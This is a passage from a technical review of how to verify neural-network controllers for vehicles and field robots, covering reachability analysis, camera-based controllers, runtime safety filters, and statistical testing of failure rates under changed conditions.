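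A neural network trained with a penalty for violating the equation at sampled states can replace the grid, so memory no longer grows exponentially with the number of variables. However, a small average error in the equation does not guarantee that V has the right sign everywhere, and a wrong sign can mark an unsafe state as safe. A tester can simulate the closed loop from states marked as safe, using the disturbances that the learned function predicts to be worst. These simulations can disprove the safety claim but cannot prove it. For a proof, the tester can use a network verifier to check whether the learned function is a valid barrier function. Conformal methods instead give a statistical guarantee by shrinking the claimed safe set by a margin estimated from trials.

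### Controllers that act on uncertain estimates

A controller that uses a camera or satellite receiver acts on an estimate of the state. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) treat the estimation error as a second adversary. They combine the sensor, estimator and controller into one closed loop whose only outside inputs are the disturbance and a bounded estimation error, and the Hamiltonian H takes the worst combination of the two. If the controller is simple, they calculate H exactly. For a neural network, they use a verifier to bound the commands it could give for any estimate within the error range, and assume the worst command within those bounds. The result may be too cautious, but it never understates the danger if the disturbance and estimation error stay within their stated bounds.

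Their first case is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s along a runway and must stay within 10 m of the centre line. A network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a short formula converts these into a steering command. The team used simulated test images to set error bounds that covered different shares of the observed errors. Analysing a 20-second run took at most two seconds on a graphics processor.

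The analysis proved the aircraft safe from its starting position when the error bounds covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7% the proof failed, but other settings of the same steering formula still passed, so a developer could use the analysis to choose a safer controller. The worst-case runs also showed that one controller failed because it reacted so strongly to a wrong position estimate that it steered the aircraft off the runway.

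The 99.68% is the share of test images with errors within the bound, not the probability that the aircraft stays on the runway. Roughly one image in 300 has an error beyond the bound. The proof does not cover a run that includes even one such image, although a single one is unlikely to move the aircraft 10 m. The proof is also conservative because it allows for the largest covered error at every instant, in the most harmful direction.

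The second case is a rover that navigates around obstacles at 1 m/s in the dark. Its position error grows by up to 0.1 m per second along each axis while the headlights are off, and turning them on resets the error to zero. The rover's controller is a neural network that imitates a slower planning algorithm. Lin and colleagues found that the unsafe region was consistently larger for the network than for the original planner. The difference is due partly to imperfect imitation and partly to loose bounds on the network's output, and the comparison does not separate the two. Bounding the output took about 30 minutes, and calculating the value function took about 20 seconds. They used the result to derive how long the rover can safely drive from each state with its headlights off.

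They also ran 10,000 simulations of the original planner from each grid point, with random estimation errors. The simulations found no collision from many states where the analysis did. Independent random errors tend to cancel, so such simulations underestimate the collision risk for a perception system whose errors persist over consecutive time steps.

A simpler test with one obstacle compared the Hamilton–Jacobi method with NNV. NNV's unsafe regions were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large, and the ratio grew with the horizon as the error from enclosing sets in boxes (the wrapping effect) accumulated. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor. The developers of the Hamilton–Jacobi method chose this single problem, which has only three state variables, so the result is weak evidence about vehicle models with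 more variables. The Hamilton–Jacobi grid would soon become unmanageable for those models, whereas set-based tools have already handled 12 variables.

### Controllers that steer from camera images

If a network steers directly from pixels, the tester needs to know which images the camera can produce in each state. The standard approach in network verification allows every pixel to change by a small amount, but this is a poor model of a moving camera. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight change in the camera's angle can alter every pixel, and that a pixel-by-pixel bound loose enough to cover such changes would be useless.

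In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a second network to generate images from the vehicle's state s and a list of random numbers z, which stands for lighting, road texture and other variation. A verifier can then treat the generator and the controller as one network that turns s and z into a command, and run the forward loop over all values of z.

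To apply to the real vehicle, the analysis assumes that for every state and every real scene, some value of z produces an image within a distance ε of what the camera would record. If this holds, and the verifier also allows for image changes of up to ε, the calculated reachable set contains every state that the real vehicle can reach. The proof is by induction over time steps. If the calculated set contains the true state at one step, the images covered by the verifier include the true image, so the calculated commands include the true command and the next calculated set contains the true next state.

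The guarantee is "semi-probabilistic" because it covers the worst case over z but only a sample of starting states. If |V| of N independent starting states pass the check, then with confidence 1−δ the probability that a new starting state is safe is at least

|V|/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

An earlier version of the paper, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), used 2,000 starting states. At 95% confidence the second term is 0.03, so even if every state passes, the guarantee is only 97%. A tester would need about 18,400 starting states, all passing, to support the 1% limit used for the crop-row robot.

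That version tested the method on aircraft taxiing, lane following in the driving simulator CARLA, and a one-tenth-scale car in a model city. Training with a penalty for fast-growing reachable sets raised the guaranteed probability well above that of three other safe-learning methods, while driving performance stayed about the same. But the generated images were greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels, and ten random numbers described all the variation in a scene. For the scale car, the team adapted the CARLA image generator using 400 hand-labelled photographs. At this resolution a distant pedestrian would occupy a fraction of a pixel, so the method is still far from covering the camera systems in cars.

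### What the proof implies for a real camera

A proof about generated images establishes that the controller is safe when its camera images match those the generator produces. It applies to a real camera only as far as the assumption about ε holds, and nobody can check that assumption for every state and scene. Ma and colleagues report validating it in their experiments, but a finite set of photographs can only refute it, not prove it. Estornell and colleagues make the same objection to learned image models in general, because reachable sets computed with these models may omit states that the vehicle can reach.

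Suppose the crop-row robot's generator was trained on photographs taken in dry weeks. After rain, puddles reflect the sky between the rows, and no value of z produces a similar image. The theorem is still valid, but it doesn't apply here because its assumption is false, so the robot may steer towards the reflection. The same applies to mud on the lens or a new crop variety.

Replacing the learned generator with a known geometric model removes part of the problem. Estornell and colleagues divide the image into objects, such as the two arms of a jointed pendulum, and calculate how each object moves across the image as the state changes. They derive an upper and lower bound for every pixel, combine the objects into one image and pass the bounds through the controller and the vehicle model. The resulting enclosure is sound for the stated scene. They tested the method on three standard control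 tasks with simple computer-drawn images, including a cart with a pole, but a field full of plants is harder to describe this way.

A tester who accepts a learned generator can still check it for gaps. The robot drives along surveyed rows, so the true position for each photograph is known. For each photograph, the tester can compare the network's actual steering command with the range that the verifier calculated for that position. This is more direct than searching for the value of z that gives the closest generated image and recording the distance, because the reachable set depends on the image only through the steering command. A command outside the range disproves the assumption in a way that affects the proof, even if the two images look alike. If the command is within the range, the proof is unaffected, even by large differences between the images.

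The photographs, like the disturbance records, must not have been used to build the model under test. Because they are a sample, the final claim is statistical, even if the reachability calculation is rigorous.

### Reachability during driving

The analyses so far run before release and must cover every situation in advance. A car can also calculate reachable sets while it drives, for the traffic around it. The network then needs no analysis, so this approach suits a driving controller trained by reinforcement learning whose network is too large to verify.

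At each planning step, the learned driver proposes an action. A separate program calculates where the car could be if it takes the action and then makes an emergency stop, and where other road users could be over the same period. If the two regions do not overlap at any moment, the car takes the action. Otherwise, it makes the emergency stop that passed the check one step earlier. Since every accepted action leaves a verified stop available, the safety argument covers the whole trip. A barrier-based safety filter works similarly but uses a set of safe states calculated beforehand.

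Suppose the learned controller's car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m behind another car doing 15 m/s. If the car in front can brake at up to 8 m/s², it may stop after only 14 m, which leaves the controller's car 44 m to stop in. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 40 m. If the controller's proposed action is to hold speed for another 0.2 seconds before braking, the car needs 44 m and can still just stop in time. If the proposed action is to hold speed for half a second, the car needs 50 m, and the program rejects the action.

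The acceptance test must now check that this program finishes its calculation within each planning step and that its braking figure holds on the wettest road in the operational design domain. The predictions also rest on assumptions about other road users, which in the example are that the car in front brakes no harder than 8 m/s² and that nobody cuts into the gap. If the program allows for every physically possible movement, the reachable regions of nearby cars soon fill the road and the car can hardly move in dense traffic. If it instead assumes that others obey traffic rules, the guarantee no longer holds when someone breaks them.

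If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the program computes no reachable region for that person and would approve a path through them. The tester therefore has to add a region for anyone who might be hidden behind a parked van, and measure how often the perception system overlooks people in plain view.

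## Estimating failure rates from simulated and real trials

Trials can test a controller whose network is too large to verify. The tester treats the closed loop as a black box:

1. Freeze the network, and fix ε, K, p and β.
2. Draw a starting state and a sequence of disturbances at random from the conditions that the claim covers. In a field, the soil and weather supply the disturbances.
3. Run the closed loop for K steps and record the lowest value of h.
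4. Count the run as a failure if that value is below −ε.
5. Repeat with fresh draws.

The number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. But the estimate applies only to the conditions the tester sampled from, and simulated trials do not show how closely the simulator matches the field.

### The zero-failure rule

If a controller fails in a share p of all runs, the probability that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The tester needs enough runs to bring this probability down to β, which leads to the same formula as for recorded pushes:

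n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, β is 5% and the answer is close to 3/p.

| Failure probability supported | Clean runs needed | Driving time for one-minute rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 500 hours |

The crop-row robot's criterion allows a 1% failure rate per row, so testing it takes 299 rows. The flat-piece barrier method needed 12 hours of recorded pushes for the same criterion, and those pushes had to be independent. The row test counts each whole row as one trial, so only the rows have to be independent, and pushes within a row can depend on each other in any way.

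Running every trial on the same day can hide a high failure rate. Suppose one day in twenty is windy, and the robot fails in half its rows on windy days and never on calm ones. It then fails in 2.5% of all rows. But a tester who runs all 299 rows on one randomly chosen day has a 95% chance of picking a calm day and passing the robot. If each row were run on a different randomly chosen day, the robot's chance of passing would be about 1 in 2,000.

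The rule also rejects many controllers that meet the limit. A robot that fails in 0.5% of rows, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 rows without a failure. A robot would need a failure rate of about 0.017%, roughly one-sixtieth of the limit, to pass 95% of the time.

### Tests that allow some failures

A longer test can tolerate a few failures. The Clopper–Pearson method gives the limit that the data then support. If the tester sees k failures in n runs, the upper limit P is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly β:

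Σ C(n, i) Pⁱ (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = β, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. With k = 0, the formula becomes the zero-failure rule. One failure in 299 rows raises the upper limit from 1.0% to 1.6%. For a two-sided 95% interval, the tester replaces β with 2.5% and calculates a lower limit in the same way, from the probability of k or more failures. The method is exact in that its confidence never falls below the stated level for any sample size. The usual normal approximation is unsuitable here because it gives a zero-width interval when there are no failures.

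The next table shows how many rows the crop-row robot needs for the 1% criterion at 95% confidence, and how likely two good controllers are to pass.

| Failures allowed | Rows | Chance of a pass at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of a pass at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | Over 99.9% |

The tester has to choose the row of the table before starting. Suppose the plan is 299 trials with no failures, but after one failure the tester extends the test to 473 trials, the correct length for a test that allows one failure. A controller with a true failure rate of 1% now has two ways to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

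### Bounding the depth of violations

The same 299 runs also give an upper bound on violation depth for all but 1% of rows. The 99th percentile is the depth that only 1% of rows exceed. The chance that all 299 tested rows stay below it is at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so with 95% confidence the deepest violation in the test is at least as large as the 99th percentile. If the worst of the 299 rows went 3.8 cm past the limit, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of rows go deeper than 3.8 cm.

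This needs no assumption about the distribution of depths. The calculation uses the lowest h, so the tester should record it and not just a pass or fail. If no row breaks the limit and the smallest margin is 2 cm, then by the same argument at least 99% of rows keep a margin of 2 cm or more. The bound does not limit the depth in the remaining 1% of rows, and it depends on a single run. With 473 runs, the tester can use the second-deepest violation instead, so that one unusual row affects the result less.

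### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the recorded depths to bound the depth of the next row. If the robot has completed 299 rows and starts another under unchanged conditions, the chance that the new row's depth exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1 in 300, by the argument used earlier for the largest of 999 pushes. That argument requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the rows would not change their joint probabilities.

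More generally, the tester computes a score for each of n runs, such as the violation depth, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. The bound is the score at position

(1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

and the next run's score stays within it with probability at least 1 − α. For α = 1%, 99 runs are enough, and the bound is the largest score among them.

The conformal guarantee needs fewer runs than the zero-failure rule's 299 because its 1% is an average over all the test sets that the tester might have drawn. If many testers each did 99 runs and used their deepest violation as the bound, at most 1% of the next runs across all testers would exceed their tester's bound. But for up to 37% of the testers, more than 1% of future runs would exceed the bound. An assessor has only one test set and has to know how far to trust it. With 299 runs, at most 5% of test sets give a bound that more than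 1% of future runs exceed.

After n runs without a failure, the average guarantee limits the failure probability to 1/(n + 1), while the guarantee at 95% confidence limits it to about 3/n. A paper that reports the average guarantee can therefore appear to support a failure rate about three times lower than its test set supports at 95% confidence.

### A tracking controller with 1,000 clean runs

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to certify a network that steers a simulated car past three obstacles to a target area. For each step of a planned route, they calculated a set of states from which the car could still finish safely, then trained the network to steer towards the centre of the next set. This training does not guarantee that the network succeeds, and they judged reachability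 tools impractical for so many steps.

The score for each run was the total distance by which the car strayed outside a chain of safe boxes along the route, added up over all steps, plus any distance from the target at the end. The team tested three routes with 1,000 runs each, using random starting states and disturbances up to three times as large as in the design model. Every run scored zero. For one route, they also enlarged the starting region by 10%, 20% and 30%, and all 1,000 runs at each size scored zero.

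Xu and colleagues conclude that any future run is safe "at 99.9% confidence". Their theorem guarantees a probability of 1,000/1,001, but only as an average over possible sets of test runs. At 95% confidence, 1,000 runs without a failure show that the failure probability is at most 0.3%, not 0.1%. A controller that fails in 0.2% of runs would still complete 1,000 runs without a failure about one time in seven. Each simulated run took roughly 0.025 seconds, so the 2,995 failure-free runs needed to lower the limit to 0.1% would have taken little more than a minute per case.

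### A safety filter with 50 trials

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) applied conformal prediction at two stages. A simulated car has to overtake a slower vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. Its ordinary controller drives straight ahead and ignores both vehicles. A filter predicts the next state and uses a learned value function to estimate the safety margin that a learned fallback controller could keep from there. If this estimate, minus an allowance for error, is zero or less, the fallback controller takes over.

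The team used conformal prediction to set the allowance for overestimates by the value function. They took 10,000 states from simulated runs, let the fallback controller drive from each one, and recorded how much the value function overestimated the result. With α = 6%, the allowance covers about 94% of these errors.

They trained five filters that differed only in their random starting weights and combined them into an ensemble that followed whichever filter predicted the largest margin after its allowance. Each version had 50 trials.

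| Controller | Failures in 50 trials | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller alone | 23 | 32% to 61% |
| Worst single filter | 11 | 12% to 36% |
| Best single filter | 1 | 0.05% to 11% |
| Ensemble | 2 | 0.5% to 14% |

The Clopper–Pearson intervals show that the filters helped, but 50 trials are too few to rank the ensemble against the best single filter. The ensemble's practical advantage is that the developer does not need to know in advance which filter is bad.

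The filter that performed worst had the largest allowance, which should have made it the most cautious. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that it switched to its fallback controller so early that the controller reached states unlike those in its training data. The calibration runs used a different switching threshold, so their states were not exchangeable with those of the finished system, and the guarantee on the allowance may not hold.

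The second stage avoids this problem by testing the finished system on whole runs from newly drawn starting states. For k failures in N runs, Tabbara and colleagues model the probability of a safe run as Beta(N − k, k + 1). For 2 failures in 50, this distribution has a mean of 94%, and 5% of it lies below 88%. The 88% figure is the Clopper–Pearson limit, so the ensemble's trials support a failure rate of at most 12% with 95% confidence. The paper's proof chooses α after counting the failures, whereas the standard conformal guarantee requires choosing it beforehand. The Clopper–Pearson limit does not have this weakness, so an assessor should use it.

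### Why road driving alone is slow

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure rule to US roads by treating each mile as a trial. Human drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate would require 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

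This requirement assumes no deaths during the test, and one death raises it to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a tester needs to observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. To have an 80% chance of showing a true 20% improvement over human drivers, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Injuries are more frequent, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show with 95% confidence that the injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

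Fleets are now far larger than the 100 cars in that calculation. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Waymo put the total at 271.3 million by June 2026. 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026) reports that Alphabet's chief executive put it above 300 million in October. The fleet has now driven the distance that seemed impractical in 2016, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

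Driving 275 million miles without a death does not by itself prove the claim. Waymo's comparison covers city streets in five metropolitan areas, while the 1.09 figure covers all US roads. The software has also changed as the miles accumulated. In a mailing-list post by Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that the calculation assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". At the pace of early 2026, about 100 million miles in six months, a single unchanged version would need more than 16 months to drive 275 million miles. Developers release new versions much more often, so they need another argument that miles driven by an old version count towards a new one.

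### Importance sampling

Accelerated testing makes failures more frequent in simulation, then corrects the estimated failure rate for the increase. Suppose low sun blinds the crop-row robot's camera in one row out of 1,000. The robot fails in a tenth of those rows and never in others, so its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 rows. Estimating this rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, which would require about 960,000 single-row runs without acceleration.

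With importance sampling, the tester puts low sun into half the runs. Each of these runs counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 ordinary runs, and each of the others as 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The estimate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by the number of runs, and it is correct on average. About 1,825 runs give the same precision, which is over 500 times fewer. Putting low sun into every run would halve that number, but the tester could not detect failures that occur without low sun.

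The changed distribution that the tester samples from is called the proposal. A poor proposal can produce an estimate that looks precise but is much too low. Suppose the robot also fails in one row out of 5,000 because of something nobody thought of, such as a rut hidden by grass, making the true failure rate 0.03%. About 912 of the 1,825 runs have no low sun, and there is an 83% chance that none of them fails. The tester would then report about 0.01%, a third of the true rate, with a narrow error range. If one of those runs did fail, its weight of 1.998 would raise the estimate to about 0.12%, four times the true rate.

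By the zero-failure rule, 912 failure-free runs without low sun cannot support a limit below 0.33% on the failure probability for such rows. Importance sampling has made the test faster for the failures the tester expected, but not for other failures. A report should therefore give a separate limit for the runs without low sun. It should also explain where the figure of one row in 1,000 comes from, because if low sun is three times as common, the estimate for low-sun failures is three times too low.

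Long runs are also difficult because, if the tester biases every push, a run's weight is the product of one correction per step. In the Gaussian example, shifting each push by 1 cm, a fifth of its standard deviation, for 600 steps makes the weights so uneven that a handful of runs determine the estimate. Two runs whose log weights are one standard deviation apart differ in weight by a factor of more than 130.

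Dense reinforcement learning, published in 2023, addresses this problem for cars. It trains the surrounding traffic to behave dangerously, using only the moments that affect safety as training data. During a test, other road users behave normally most of the time and deviate only when a dangerous manoeuvre could matter. Fewer steps then need a correction, which keeps the weights more even. The speed-up still depends on whether the trained traffic finds the failures of the car under test. Traffic that has learned to cut in sharply, for example, may rarely produce the slow, ambiguous merge that this car handles badly.

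### Searching for rare failures

A search tool looks for starting states and disturbances that make h as low as possible, using the result of each run to choose the next. S-TaLiRo, which found car-following violations in 68% of its attempts on Comma AI's software, works this way. The 68% measures how well the tool searches, so a tester cannot turn it into a probability of failure on the road. A search that finds no failures does not provide a confidence level. Any failures it finds are still useful for designing the proposal distribution in importance sampling.

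Splitting estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. The tester sets intermediate levels, for example errors of 0.15 m, 0.20 m and 0.25 m on the way to 0.30 m, and restarts many copies of the simulation from runs that reached each level. If one run in ten passes each stage, the probability of reaching 0.30 m is 1 in 10,000. In the ideal case, 1,000 runs per stage, or 4,000 in total, give the same precision as about 280,000 ordinary runs, a speed-up of about 70 times. Splitting works for failures that build up gradually, such as drifting out of a row. It helps little when a camera suddenly misses a pedestrian, because there may be no intermediate level to restart from.

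Kalra and Paddock list accelerated testing and simulation among the methods that could supplement road driving, but they add that even with these it may be impossible to establish a car's safety before the public uses it.

### Retraining after a failed test

Suppose the crop-row robot fails in four of its 299 rows. The developer adds those rows to the training data, retrains the network and repeats the test on the same 299 rows without a failure. The formula would again give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate with 95% confidence, but that confidence is no longer justified because the network has been adjusted to these rows. In an extreme case, it could memorise the right commands for all 299 rows and fail everywhere else.

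Fresh rows remove this problem, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If retraining leaves the true failure rate at 1%, the robot has a 5% chance of passing on each new set of 299 rows, and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

The same thing happens when a developer tests several candidates and submits the best. If ten networks each fail in 4% of runs and each gets 50 trials, there is a 75% chance that at least one will have no failures. The developer may use those trials to choose a candidate, but has to test the chosen one on new runs.

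To allow for repeated attempts, the assessor can divide the 5% among them in advance, for example by allotting 2.5% to the first attempt, 1.25% to the second, and so on, halving each time. For the 1% criterion, the first four attempts then require 368, 437, 505 and 574 clean rows. However many attempts the developer makes, the chance that a controller with a failure rate above 1% passes any of them stays below 5%. Each attempt needs new rows, and every earlier attempt counts, even if the developer did not report it.

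The assessor should also draw the starting states and disturbances after the developer has frozen the network, and keep them secret until the test is over. The assessor can then give the developer the failed runs for retraining. Repeating these runs later is a good way to check whether an old fault has returned, but the results should not count towards the failure rate.

New simulator runs require only computing time, but the first field attempt under this scheme takes about six hours of driving and the fourth nearly ten, ideally spread over many days. The developer therefore has good reason to look for faults in simulation and on old rows first, and to request new field trials only when the robot is likely to pass.

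## Carrying a safety result over to changed conditions

A failure rate measured in trials applies to the conditions and network version tested, but both change in service.

| What changes | Example | What it undermines |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Tighter turns bring the robot into rows 0.3 m off the line | A claim for starts within 0.2 m |
| Disturbances | A windier season | The bound D or the assumed distribution |
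| Sensor appearance | Low sun, mud on the lens, a new crop variety | The bound on perception errors |
| Terrain | Wet soil weakens the steering | The vehicle model |
| Other road users | Pedestrians step out sooner | The predictions of their movement |
| The controller | The developer retrains the network | Every proof and trial of the old network |

No safety guarantee holds if conditions can change without limit. If the crop-row robot fails in 1% of test rows, some combinations of start, pushes and images make it fail, and a new field could produce one of them in every row. The failure rate would then be 100%, even though the test was sound. A tester who makes a claim about new conditions therefore has to state the largest shift it covers.

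A worst-case proof already contains such a limit. The dry-field proof, for example, holds for any distribution of pushes up to 0.06 m. A failure rate measured in trials doesn't contain one, so the tester has to add it.

### Three transfer rules

Let p be the failure rate in the test and q the rate in deployment. Statisticians measure the shift between test and deployment conditions in several ways, and each gives a different limit on q.

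**Total variation distance** is the largest difference in any event's probability between the test conditions and the changed conditions. Failure is an event, so the failure probability under the changed conditions, q, is at most the failure probability under the test conditions, p, plus the distance. If p is 1% and the distance is 0.05, q is at most 6%.

**Kullback–Leibler divergence** from deployment to test is the average, over deployment runs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each run is in deployment than in the test. The rule is

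q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ divergence

For p = 1% and a divergence of 0.05, the largest q that satisfies this is about 5.5%. If the divergence of 0.05 were measured from test to deployment instead, the largest q would be about 7.8%.

**A limit on the likelihood ratio** means that no kind of run is more than, say, three times as likely in deployment as in the test. Failures can then be at most three times as common, so q is at most 3%.

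The next table also shows the test that would support a required failure rate of 1% in deployment at 95% confidence.

| Largest shift covered | Deployment rate if the test rate is 1% | Test rate needed for 1% in deployment | Clean rows needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation 0.05 | 6% | None is low enough | – |
| Kullback–Leibler 0.05 | 5.5% | 0.0025% | About 120,000 |
| Likelihood ratio 3 | 3% | 0.33% | 898 |

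The right rule depends on the kind of shift. Suppose that 20% of the test rows were wet, and that the robot failed in 4% of wet rows and 0.25% of dry ones, or 1% overall. In a field where 60% of rows are wet, it fails in 2.5%. Wet rows are three times as common there as in the test, so the likelihood-ratio rule gives an upper bound of 3%, close to the actual rate. For the same shift, the rule based on Kullback–Leibler divergence (0.38) gives an upper bound of 18.5%, and the rule based on total variation distance (0.4) gives 41%.

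If 5% of deployment rows are of a kind the test never included, the ratio and the divergence are both infinite, so neither rule gives a limit. If the other rows are unchanged, the total variation distance is only 0.05, which limits the failure rate to 1% + 5% = 6%. Even if the robot fails in every new row, its overall failure rate is 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%, just inside that limit.

### Small shifts per step add up

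These distances compare whole runs. For example, *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) defines its permitted shift as a divergence between two distributions of complete trajectories. A shift that looks negligible in one step can therefore be large over a whole run.

If a slight slope adds a constant *m* to each Gaussian push with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, the divergence per step is *m*²/(2 × 0.05²). The total over a row of 600 steps is 600 times that, so a slope effect of only 0.65 mm per step gives a total of 0.05. Likelihood ratios multiply across steps, so a ratio of 1.0018 per step can become about 3 by the end of the row.

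The resulting limits can be very loose. A drift of 0.65 mm per step moves the robot's average position by about 3 mm and makes errors beyond 0.35 m about 1.5% more frequent, but the rule allows the failure rate to rise from 1% to 5.5%. A drift of 1 cm per step gives a divergence of 12. Any divergence above 4.6 allows a failure rate of 100%, although the robot would exceed 0.35 m in at most about 10% of rows. The rule is this loose because it must also cover shifts of the same size that occur only when the robot is most vulnerable.

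A tester can reduce this problem by comparing only the violation depths, one number per run. Whether a run fails depends only on its depth, and the distance between two distributions of depths is never greater than the distance between the distributions of the runs that produced them.

Conditions may also change during a run, for example when a car drives from sunlight into a tunnel. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) analyses each operating condition separately instead of using distances. It bounds the error probability for any sequence of those conditions as a function of the sequence's length. The method assumes that the current condition and state fully determine the distribution of perception errors. It handles switches between listed conditions, but not light that fades gradually.

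### How well a tester can estimate the shift

None of the three measures is easy to estimate. No two recordings of 600 pushes are identical, so directly comparing two sets of trajectories gives a total variation distance of 1 even if nothing has changed. Comparing violation depths helps, but if a tester sorts the depths of 300 old and 300 new rows into ten equally likely ranges, chance still produces an apparent distance of about 0.10, twice the shift in the example.

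The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if deployment contains anything that was impossible in the test, and no finite sample can rule that out. A limit on the likelihood ratio has to hold even for the rarest conditions, which have the least data. Such a limit is easiest to defend when the shift is in a condition with years of records. Weather records can show how often a region's fields are wet, but no such record exists for unfamiliar obstacles.

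Transfer rules are useful mainly when data from the new conditions are scarce, which is also when the shift is hardest to estimate. A tester with 300 rows from the new field can count the failures there, as Tabbara and colleagues did for their finished system, and does not need to measure the distance between the old and new conditions.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) say in *When Environments Shift* that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge. They suggest estimating it from a few new trajectories or, if there are none, pooling data from the most similar known conditions. A designer can also treat the size of the shift as an adjustable safety margin, but then the reliability of the stated probability depends on how accurate the guess is.

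*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) presents a way to check whether a new environment still fits the verified model, which gives a range for each probability instead of a single value. The method uses trajectories from the new environment to update a prior belief about the true probabilities, then computes the probability that these lie within the model's ranges. Suppose the model allows the camera to lose the crop row in up to 3% of cases, and the camera loses it in 4 of 100 cases on a new farm. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate is within the range is about 19%.

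### Conformal prediction under a shift

Ordinary conformal prediction gives every recorded run the same weight, which is valid only if the next run comes from the same conditions. The reweighted version weights each run by its likelihood ratio. In the field where 60% of rows are wet, each wet test row gets a weight of 3 and each dry row gets 0.5. The bound on violation depth is the depth that only 1% of the total weight exceeds, counting the next row as if its violation were infinitely deep.

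Reweighting requires more data. The next row may be wet and have a weight of 3, so a 1% bound requires 297 test rows instead of 99. Because the weights are uneven, 1,000 recorded rows provide about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones. The method also assumes that wet rows in the new field are like wet rows in the test. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) adds in its literature review that developers have to estimate the ratios in practice, which can weaken the guarantee.

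Adaptive conformal prediction, which needs no ratios, widens the bound after each miss and narrows it after each success, so that the long-run share of misses approaches the target. That share is an average over time, so a robot could meet the target and still miss in most rows on the first wet day.

In the worst-case version, the tester chooses a bound that holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the test data. If the target is 90% and the total variation distance is at most 0.05, the tester uses the 95th percentile of the recorded depths instead of the 90th. This method cannot guarantee a 99% target at that distance.

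The Lévy–Prokhorov distance is often more realistic for a vehicle because it allows every run to get slightly worse and a small share of runs to change completely. For example, soft soil might make each violation up to 1 cm deeper, while 2% of rows contain something new. For a 90% target, the tester then takes the 92nd percentile and adds 1 cm.

Rahaman and colleagues combined a worst-case bound with data generated for the current conditions. Their planner has to avoid two other road users, whose paths it predicts. It first measures an observable feature of the traffic, which in their experiment was the average sideways speed of those two road users. A diffusion model then generates typical prediction errors for that speed. The planner keeps clear of regions large enough to cover these errors plus an allowance for the model's inaccuracy.

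The method was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor with ten shifted environments and a target of 90% coverage. A planner that used data from only one environment frequently broke the safety constraint when it planned once without correcting its route. Using generated data without the extra allowance also led to violations. With the allowance, both versions of the method kept near-perfect safety and met the coverage target in all ten environments. Replanning repeatedly also reduced collisions for the weaker methods, even where their predictions no longer had the promised coverage.

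The shifts were modest. The other agents' speeds came from a range of 0.55 to 1.05 instead of 0.5 to 1.0, and their destinations moved sideways. The diffusion model had trained on five of the ten environments, and four of the other five lay between those, so the experiment mainly tests interpolation. Computing time is another obstacle, because each planning step took up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated samples, but the simulated car updated every eighth of a second.

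### When others react to the new controller

A new controller can also change how other people behave. If a car leaves pedestrians less room, they may stop, speed up or step aside, and predictions recorded with the old controller no longer apply. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a circular dependency in which the car's plan depends on the safety radius around each pedestrian's predicted path, and the radius needed depends on how pedestrians react to the plan.

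They solve it by changing the controller in limited steps. After driving with the current radius r, the developer calculates the radius q that would have covered the observed behaviour. The next radius must be at least

q + κ × (change in radius)

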